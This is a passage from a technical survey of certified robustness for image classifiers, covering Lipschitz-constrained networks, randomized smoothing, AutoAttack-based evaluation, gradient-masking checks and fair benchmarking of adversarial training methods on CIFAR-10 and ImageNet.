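The method did less well on a 16-layer network for SVHN. Clean accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%, while accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 rose from 20.98% to 55.11%. The median guaranteed radius was only about 0.03. The attack used 100 steps and no restarts, so 55.11% may be too high, but most of the gap between the guaranteed radius and the attack result probably comes from multiplying the Lipschitz constants of so many layers.

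### Layers that satisfy the limit by construction

A network whose layers all have constant 1 has constant at most 1 itself. Orthogonal weight matrices are the natural choice, because they preserve the length of every input and so waste none of the allowed slope. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty on $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert^2$ pushes each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality. It normally stops short of exact orthogonality, so the constant still has to be checked.
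- A formula turns free parameters into a suitable matrix. For any square matrix $\theta$, for example, $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$ is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation.
- The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step.

These networks still need a margin loss. A typical one subtracts $\sqrt2\epsilon$ from the correct logit and then divides the logits by a temperature. The subtraction has the same effect as the third step of Lipschitz-margin training. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

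A comparison around one CIFAR-10 image shows why the Lipschitz limit matters more than the margin. An ordinary network had a logit margin of 10.2 on the image but misclassified an input about 0.07 away. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 needed a margin of only 0.34 to guarantee a radius of 0.24.

In principle, a Lipschitz limit does not restrict the decision boundary. For two classes, the signed distance to any boundary has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies the exact radius, but a network's layers may be unable to represent that function. Plain ReLU networks with norm limits cannot represent even the absolute value function at its full slope. Activations that sort values instead of setting negative ones to zero avoid this problem, as do certain residual ReLU networks, which can approximate every function with constant 1. Brau and colleagues note that these approximation results cover only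 single-output networks. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Why estimates at data points certify nothing

The derivation requires a limit on the network's slope that holds at every point the attacker can reach. The first-order margin estimate could far exceed the distance to the nearest error because it uses only the slope at the image. Penalizing gradients at the training images has the same weakness, since the network can still be steep elsewhere. The limit can apply to a single region if it holds throughout that region, but sampling slopes there can't establish it, because the samples give only a lower bound on the steepest slope.

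Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a valid global Lipschitz limit with local estimates for a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. With the global limit, on a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the guarantee covered every successful CIFAR-10 attack within the radius. With local estimates on an ordinary network, the detector still rejected every attack in the test, but the guarantee covered only 62–82% of them.

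Even a global limit can be underestimated. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early inflates the radius. If the true constant is 5 and the estimate is 4, a margin of 1.5 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.375 instead of 0.3. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction that gives each run at least a 20% chance of producing an upper bound. Taking the largest result of 128 runs reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

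Brau and colleagues describe a case where such errors mattered. Researchers formally checked the released code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method, and found that it could certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 for a network that had adversarial examples within that radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing puts no limit on the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier $g$. Its prediction is the class that $f$ most often assigns to copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. If $f$ gives the top class to a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all noisy copies, the prediction of $g$ stays the same within the radius

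$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p=0.90$ gives a radius of 0.32 and $p=0.99$ gives 0.58.

Among base classifiers that classify a share $p$ of the noisy copies correctly, the worst case is the one that loses the most correct votes when the attacker adds $\delta$. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to $\delta$, and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input. After the attack, its share of correct votes is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$, which exceeds one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$. Every other base classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many correct votes. No proof that uses only $p$ can give a larger radius, because the base classifier might be this worst case.

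The binary formula treats all the other votes as if they went to a single class. If the runner-up's share is $p_B$, a larger radius holds:

$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p=0.6$ and $p_B=0.1$, this gives 0.19, compared with 0.06 from the binary formula.

Smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues explain that $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base network. This function is zero where the vote is tied, so dividing its value by $1/\sigma$ gives the binary radius.

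Probabilistically robust training also trained the network to classify 99% of random perturbations correctly, but it gave almost no protection. It drew the perturbations from the same set the attacker chooses from, and tested the network without a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Smoothing uses much larger noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a length of about 14, which is 24 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58.

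### Sampling and confidence

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each image:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. New copies are necessary because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $\underline p$ on the candidate's true share, with a 0.1% chance of being too high.
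4. If $\underline p$ exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

With $\sigma=0.25$, 99 votes out of 100 guarantee a radius of 0.34, while 99,000 out of 100,000 guarantee 0.57. If all 100,000 votes agree, the radius is 0.95, so $\sigma=0.25$ cannot certify a radius of 1 with this many samples. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each image, so on average up to 10 of 10,000 certificates may be wrong.

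The certificate covers $g$, not the base network $f$. An attacker may be able to fool $f$ at a point well within the radius, so every prediction needs its own vote to keep the guarantee. On ImageNet, a vote of 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### Training the base network to enlarge the radius

Ordinary training doesn't include heavily noisy images, so the resulting network may classify them badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ to each training image and minimise ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

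SmoothAdv, the method of Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combines noise with adversarial training. Its attack targets the smoothed classifier. With $p_y$ for the base network's probability of the correct class and $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$ for noise samples, it looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\ -\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\Big)$$

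Training then lowers the loss on noisy copies of the attacked image. The attack averages the probabilities, as a vote would, before taking the logarithm. If two noisy copies assign probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to the correct class, this loss is 0.69, whereas averaging the two separate losses would give 1.97, almost all of it from the second copy. Salman and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than all earlier $\ell_2$ methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

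MACER, which Zhai and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MACER*, needs no attack because it maximises the radius formula directly. Let $\bar p$ be the class probabilities averaged over noisy copies of a training image. The estimated radius and the loss are

$$\hat R(x)=\frac\sigma2\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_y)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{j\ne y}\bar p_j\big)\Big),\qquad -\log\bar p_y+\lambda\max\{0,\ R_{\max}-\hat R(x)\}$$

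The second part of the loss applies only to correctly classified images. With $\sigma=0.25$, $\bar p_y=0.9$ and a runner-up class at 0.05, the estimated radius is 0.37. The objective is the same as MMA's, except that a formula replaces the search for the nearest error, so a failed search cannot make a fragile image look safe. The formula averages probabilities over a few noisy copies, whereas a certificate counts votes, so certification still requires the full sampling procedure.

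On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, MACER certified 57% of test images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for noise training alone, and the two had nearly the same clean accuracy. Zhai and colleagues also report that MACER had a larger average certified radius than SmoothAdv and trained much faster. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER increases the average radius by 10–20% but requires more than ten times as much computation for training. Both reports can be right if the tenfold increase is relative to noise training alone. The average radius is an imperfect score for the same reason as the average margin.

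### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest Lipschitz networks so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. LipNeXt updates orthogonal matrices by small rotations, and replaces convolutions by shifting some features to neighbouring pixels. The table compares it with three earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

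| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025), 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
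| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 3.4 points higher than BRONet's when the models are nearly equal in size and train without extra data. Adding generated training images raises BRONet's certified accuracy at this radius by 12 points, far more than the change of design does. With generated images, a much larger LipNeXt model leads BRONet mainly in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at the smallest radius.

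On ImageNet, the table below adds smoothed classifiers. LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz network.

| Method | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet with generated images | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Smoothing, noise training (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, MACER (2020) | 0.5 | 68% | 57% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
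| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, noise training (2019) | 1 | 57% | 37% |

LipNeXt improves greatly on LiResNet at radius 1, but the simplest form of smoothing certified 15 points more than LipNeXt seven years earlier. Smoothing is also ahead at radius 0.14, because the 49% of images it certified at 0.5 are also safe at any smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images, but the standard error of about 2 points is too small to explain either gap. According to Hu and colleagues, later methods improved smoothing further by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification.

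The two approaches are harder to rank on CIFAR-10 because MACER's main result is an average certified radius of 0.556, while LipNeXt's main results are accuracies at fixed radii.

### Choosing between them

Smoothing's main drawback is that it has to run the classifier many times on each input. In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that speed, all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months. A Lipschitz network gives its prediction and radius in one pass, with no sampling error. Cullen, Montague and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster but support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

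Larger models may lose less accuracy under a Lipschitz limit. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought almost no further gain.

A Lipschitz network is the better choice when answers must be fast or a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable. Its user should check the Lipschitz constant of the final weights in high precision, because LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic and approximate rotations. Smoothing is better for large $\ell_2$ radii on detailed photographs, if the application allows many passes through the network per image.

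Neither method helps much with the usual $\ell_\infty$ requirements. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_\infty$ set of radius 8/255 includes changes of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. On a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, the set of radius 4/255 includes changes of $\ell_2$ length 6.1, and even at $\ell_2$ radius 3, Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images.

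## Test a trained classifier

Most large networks have no useful proof of robustness, so the main evidence for it is that attacks fail. An attack may fail because no error exists or because its search was poor. The following procedure helps tell these cases apart.

1. Fix the perturbation set before seeing any results. This means the norm, the radius, the range of valid pixel values and the test images, which must not have served to choose the checkpoint.
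2. Measure clean accuracy.
3. Run AutoAttack with its standard settings.
4. Look for signs of gradient masking, and design an attack for this particular defence.
5. Run a verifier on the images that survive every attack, if the network is small enough or has a built-in certificate.
6. Report clean, robust and certified accuracy, the number of images, and the gap between robust and certified accuracy.

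### AutoAttack's four attacks

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives four attacks. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings, so a badly tuned attack cannot inflate the result.

The first is APGD on cross-entropy, which takes 100 steps and adjusts its step size. It starts with steps of twice the radius, long enough to cross the whole set. At intervals, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This catches errors that PGD misses because of a poor step size.

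The second is APGD on the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With $z$ for the logits and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third largest of them, the basic version is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves it at −0.5, so the attack finds errors that a cross-entropy attack misses when the logits are very large. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 in ImageNet.

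FAB, the third attack, searches for the nearest misclassified input instead of the highest loss within the radius. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can still succeed when the gradient of cross-entropy has vanished. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, so it is useful when misleading gradients cause the other attacks to fail. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a misclassification.

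Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of about 8/255 show why one attack is not enough. The first is Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, and the others come from four published defences. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
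| Defence A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Defence B | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Defence C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Defence D | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Cross-entropy attacks barely affect defences A and B, FAB finds no adversarial examples on defence C, and Square does poorly on defence D. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks. Croce and Hein nevertheless call AutoAttack a minimal test for a new defence.

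### Why margin and neighbourhood training needs extra care

Margin and neighbourhood objectives change the same scores and loss surface that an attack uses to search for adversarial examples. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the scores and surface less useful to the attack, without moving the decision boundary.

Large logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. With a logit margin of 20, the wrong classes have probabilities of about two billionths, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. If the logits grow tenfold, the margin becomes 200 and single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

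Small logits cause a different problem. They make all the probabilities nearly equal, so cross-entropy pushes the image towards the average of all the wrong classes, and this direction may not lead to the nearest one. A small gradient does no harm by itself in $\ell_\infty$, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

A flat or uneven loss surface can also stop an attack early. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) attributes inflated PGD results to label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot training target with a softer one. This is relevant to any objective with soft targets, such as regional adversarial training.

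Even an established method can produce a masked network on some runs. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. The PGD figures below are for the held-out images used to choose checkpoints, and the other figures are for test images.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square | AutoAttack |
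|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone who chose between the two runs by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would have picked the one with half the robustness. Both runs used a stability coefficient of $\beta=3$, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. With these settings, 7 of 10 seeds gave a PGD accuracy at least 8 points above the Square accuracy. All 10 seeds did so with $\beta=1$ and none with $\beta=6$. A good AutoAttack score for one TRADES network is therefore weak evidence about another network's robustness, particularly at a small $\beta$.

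### Signs of gradient masking

Several signs suggest that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Each has a simple check.

- Accuracy keeps falling with more steps or restarts. Increase both until it levels off, for example from 10 steps to 1,000. The released logit-pairing network failed this check. A level result is not proof of robustness, because an untargeted attack can settle while a targeted one still finds errors, as it did on the MMA network.
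- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. White-box attacks use the network's gradients and black-box attacks do not, so with useful gradients the first should normally do better. Run Square, and also try perturbations made against other networks.
- Accuracy stays high at a huge radius. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey one. The network gives that image a single class, so on CIFAR-10 it can be right for at most a tenth of the test images. At radius 1 the attacker can substitute any image, and accuracy must be zero unless the network always gives the same answer.
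- Dividing the logits by a constant makes the attack stronger. Try 10, 100 and 1,000. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) exposed masking in GAIRAT by rescaling its logits.

A network can be robust even when a black-box attack beats the gradient-based attacks on it. On a handwritten-digit network in Croce and Hein's test, the black-box Square attack left 93.97% accuracy and the better of the gradient-based APGD attacks left 94.88%, so the gradients were slightly misleading. But a verifier had proved the network robust on 93.32% of the images, so nearly all the measured robustness was real.

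Li and colleagues also use a measure of whether an attack has converged, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attack that has reached the point $x^k$ with loss $\ell$, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is a linear estimate of how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved to the best allowed point. Suppose an image has two pixels, the radius is 1, the gradient is $(3,-1)$ and the current perturbation is $(1,1)$. The best corner is $(1,-1)$, and the FOSC is 2. At that corner, with the same gradient, the FOSC would be 0. In the unstable TRADES runs, the FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy changed little.

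However, a low FOSC does not rule out gradient masking. If large logits have made the gradient vanish, the FOSC is zero wherever the attack stopped.

### Design an attack for the defence

An adaptive attack is one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt such an attack. The attacker must stay within the perturbation set but may otherwise use any method.

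Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all of them. The known weaknesses of each kind of training suggest where to start:

| What the defence does | Attack to try |
|---|---|
| Rewards large logit margins | Divide the logits by a constant, or maximise the DLR |
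| Searches for the nearest error during training | Target every wrong class, and start from perturbations that fool other networks |
| Penalises differences between outputs | Raise each wrong logit relative to the correct one, from many random starts |
| Uses randomness when it classifies | Average each gradient over many random draws |

BETA already fits the second row. The final score should count an image as robust only if every attack used fails on it. For example, if one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 20% under both.

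Two results make a strong case for testing defences with more than AutoAttack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automates part of the work of designing adaptive attacks by searching for one suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about equally well or better. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That attack addresses imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and a tool that improves on AutoAttack may still miss what a person who studies the defence would find.

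In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without training on adversarial examples, above the best of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison. Such a result can depend heavily on the attack. The network starts from random internal states, so Habibi and colleagues used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 draws. They also ran Square, transferred attacks, and PGD with five restarts and between 10 and 100 steps.

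These are the right kinds of check, but such a surprising result should have to meet a higher standard. Croce and Hein tested randomised defences with a version of AutoAttack that used only untargeted losses and left out FAB. A targeted attack with averaged gradients would be especially informative here, because untargeted attacks missed so many errors on the MMA network.

### Minimum-norm attacks and accuracy at every radius

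AutoAttack measures accuracy at one radius. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so it estimates each image's input margin. One version adapts APGD as follows.

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary from the gradient at the image, and use it as the first radius.
2. Take an APGD step within the current radius.
3. If the new point is misclassified, keep it if it is the closest error so far, and shrink the radius towards that error's distance. Otherwise enlarge the radius.
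4. After a fixed number of steps, return the closest error.

The distance $d(x)$ to this error is an upper bound on the true margin. The share of images with $d(x)>\epsilon$ estimates robust accuracy at every radius $\epsilon$. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 3/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 14/255, where 0 means the network misclassifies the original image. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255.

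Showing that training enlarges margins requires this whole curve, because accuracy at one radius can miss changes in the distances. Accuracy at 8/255 would be the same if the second and third images were 1/255 from an error, though the network would be much more fragile. It would also be the same if the largest distance grew from 14/255 to 30/255. The curve shows both changes, and whether a gain at large radii comes with a loss at small ones.

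The test should not rely on the same search used in training. For example, testing a DyART network with FAB alone could miss the errors that FAB missed during training.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested combinations of minimum-norm attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026). They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates queries to whichever attack most improves the combined result per query. They built the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network.

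With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations traced the accuracy curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test networks in $\ell_2$ and on 10 in $\ell_\infty$. AutoAttack's curve came from runs at about ten radii with straight lines between them. At the usual single radius, the picture depends on the norm:

| Norm | Networks where the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in measured accuracy |
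|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower measured accuracy means a stronger attack. The $\ell_2$ gain may not hold for networks trained specifically for $\ell_2$ robustness, since none of the 13 networks were. On the four CIFAR-10 networks with that training, all in the group used to build the combinations, the two methods agreed within 0.1 points. AutoAttack thus seems adequate for the norm a network was trained for, at the usual radius, while the combinations are better for curves and for some norms the network was not trained for.

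They also save computation when testing at many radii. In $\ell_2$, AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries per image for a single radius, whereas a combination of attacks covers all radii with 12,000.

Scionis and colleagues found that network rankings change considerably with the radius. In $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. In $\ell_\infty$, they saw only one pair change order beyond the usual radius, so most of the changes there must occur at smaller radii.

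One proposal is to rank networks by the area under the curve instead. This area equals the average estimated margin, which is 6.4/255 in the five-image example. It therefore has the same weakness as any average margin, and the curve itself is more informative.

Scionis and colleagues warn that the study doesn't faithfully test defences that mask gradients, because all its attacks rely on them. Tests of margin and neighbourhood methods also need Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients.

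### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so even a perfect attack gives an uncertain estimate. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 3.1 percentage points either way on 1,000 test images and 1.0 point on 10,000. It accounts only for the choice of test images, not for weak attacks or differences between training runs.

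The margin of error is smaller for the difference between two networks tested on the same images, because both networks are right or wrong together on most images. Suppose that out of 10,000 images, the first network alone is right on 300 and the second alone is right on 250. The first leads by 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about $1.96\sqrt{550}/10{,}000$, or 0.46 points.

Small samples also weaken masking checks. An extra attack that fools none of 100 surviving images might still fool up to 3% of all such images.

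### Add a verifier and report the gap

Branch and bound suits small ReLU networks, while Lipschitz networks and smoothed classifiers come with their own certificates. An attack on a smoothed classifier must target the vote over the base network's predictions on noisy inputs, rather than the base network alone. For a large adversarially trained network, certified accuracy is usually unavailable or close to zero.

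A verifier's code can also have bugs. Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers. An easy safeguard is to run the strongest attack on the images the verifier has certified. If the attack succeeds on any of them, either the proof is wrong or the attack and the verifier use different perturbation sets.

The digit network mentioned above has 98.38% clean accuracy, 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.32% certified accuracy. This result is unusually complete because only 64 of the 10,000 test images are undecided, meaning that AutoAttack didn't break them but they weren't certified either. When the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is wide, the report should state both figures.

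### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. In testing, the labels are known, so certified accuracy counts only certified predictions that are correct. In use, the labels are unknown, and a certificate shows only that the predicted class stays the same for nearby inputs. Even a classifier that always predicts the same class can be certified on every input. A certified prediction may therefore be wrong, and the input may already be an adversarial example.

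*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which exploits this by making changes that exceed the certified radius but remain hard to see. The network then gives the altered image a "spoofed" certificate.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker may use another norm, or rotate the image. An $\ell_2$ certificate of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255. They also warn that an attacker can learn from certificates where not to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. Restricting access would help little against an attacker who has the network and can compute the certificates.

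They consider two replies. The first is that incomplete protection is better than none. They agree but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards, which would turn certification into "security theatre". The second is that certification is still research for technical users, so public misunderstanding is a problem for later. They answer that deployment decisions involve people who don't know the technical limits, so researchers should explain those limits now.

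The first reply is stronger than Cullen and colleagues acknowledge when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose a possibly attacked image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker can move images by at most 0.3. The original image is then inside the certified region, so the attack has not changed the predicted class, though that class may still be wrong. The Shadow Attack succeeds by moving images further than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues' concern about complacency is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, and it applies more to how people present certificates than to the proofs.

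## Compare training methods on equal terms

We can't tell from a reliable robust accuracy alone which part of the training produced it. On the RobustBench leaderboard, MART has 56.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TRADES has 53.08%. But when Xu and colleagues trained both methods on the same network, TRADES led by 1.4 points. The order probably changed because the leaderboard's MART network had extra training images and its TRADES network had none, according to an early copy of the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues.

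GAIRAT's scores differ even more, at 59.64% on the leaderboard and 38.16% in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Another network with the same architecture and additional unlabelled images has almost the same leaderboard score (59.53%), so extra data probably helped GAIRAT too.

### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench has tracks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in $\ell_\infty$, for CIFAR-10 in $\ell_2$, and for common corruptions such as fog and blur. Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally nonzero, its forward pass contains no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rule against randomness would exclude Habibi and colleagues' network, which starts from random internal states.

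The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, but anyone may submit a stronger attack, and it shows the lowest accuracy found so far. This practice seems to have changed which network ranks first. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores, ranks a network called MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$ with 75.28%. The model list by Croce and colleagues gives 73.10% for a MeanSparse network with the same architecture and clean accuracy, which puts it second. In $\ell_2$, Bunzel gives MeanSparse 87.28%, but the list ranks it below a network with 84.97%. A stronger attack than AutoAttack most likely explains both differences.

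The list below gives the top CIFAR-10 entries in $\ell_\infty$ and the main idea of each, taken from its paper's title. WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design.

| Rank | Main idea | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | A change to the features after training (MeanSparse) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
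| 3 | Scaling laws | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Architecture | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Better generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 9 | A new loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| 10 | Better generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The list suggests that data and network size account for more of the progress than new objectives do. None of the top eight titles mentions a new training loss, though titles are only a rough guide to methods. The ninth does, and it leads the tenth, which has the same architecture, by 0.42 points. The method in tenth place also appears in fifth place with a larger network, where it scores 3.4 points higher. Another method on the list gains even more from extra images, scoring 57.14% without them and 65.87% with them on the same architecture.

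### Differences that can reverse a ranking

The effects below are often larger than the difference between two training objectives. The architecture and data rows come from the RobustBench list, and the others come from comparisons by Pan, Pan and Yao; Robey and colleagues; Kaulen and colleagues; and Xu and colleagues.

| Difference | Size of the effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 67.31% to 70.69% with a larger network | Use the same network for every objective |
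| Extra or generated images | 57.14% to 65.87% | Use the same images for every objective |
| Training length | One-step training collapses around epoch 20, so it can look competitive in a shorter run | Give each method equal computation and test at several lengths |
| Weight averaging | 44.33% to 50.49% for PGD training | Average the weights for every method |
| Checkpoint choice | BETA-AT leads PGD training by 1.5 points under APGD at the last checkpoint, but not at the best one | Choose every checkpoint by the same rule on held-out images |
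| Tuning effort | CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rises from 57.11% to 60.94% | Allow the same number of trials |
| Test radius | DyART leads TRADES at 8/255 and trails it at 12/255 | Test at every relevant radius |

Even rounding the radius can affect a comparison. Early leaderboard entries, including TRADES, rounded 8/255 down to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. Near this radius, TRADES loses roughly four points of robust accuracy for each additional 1/255, so the rounding raises its score by about 0.4 points. DyART's lead over TRADES in Xu and colleagues' table is about the same size, although both methods were tested at the same radius there.

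Each method needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials, because a learning rate or loss weight that suits one objective may disadvantage another. This probably happened to CC-Dist when Melis and colleagues ran it with settings tuned for AD-CERT.

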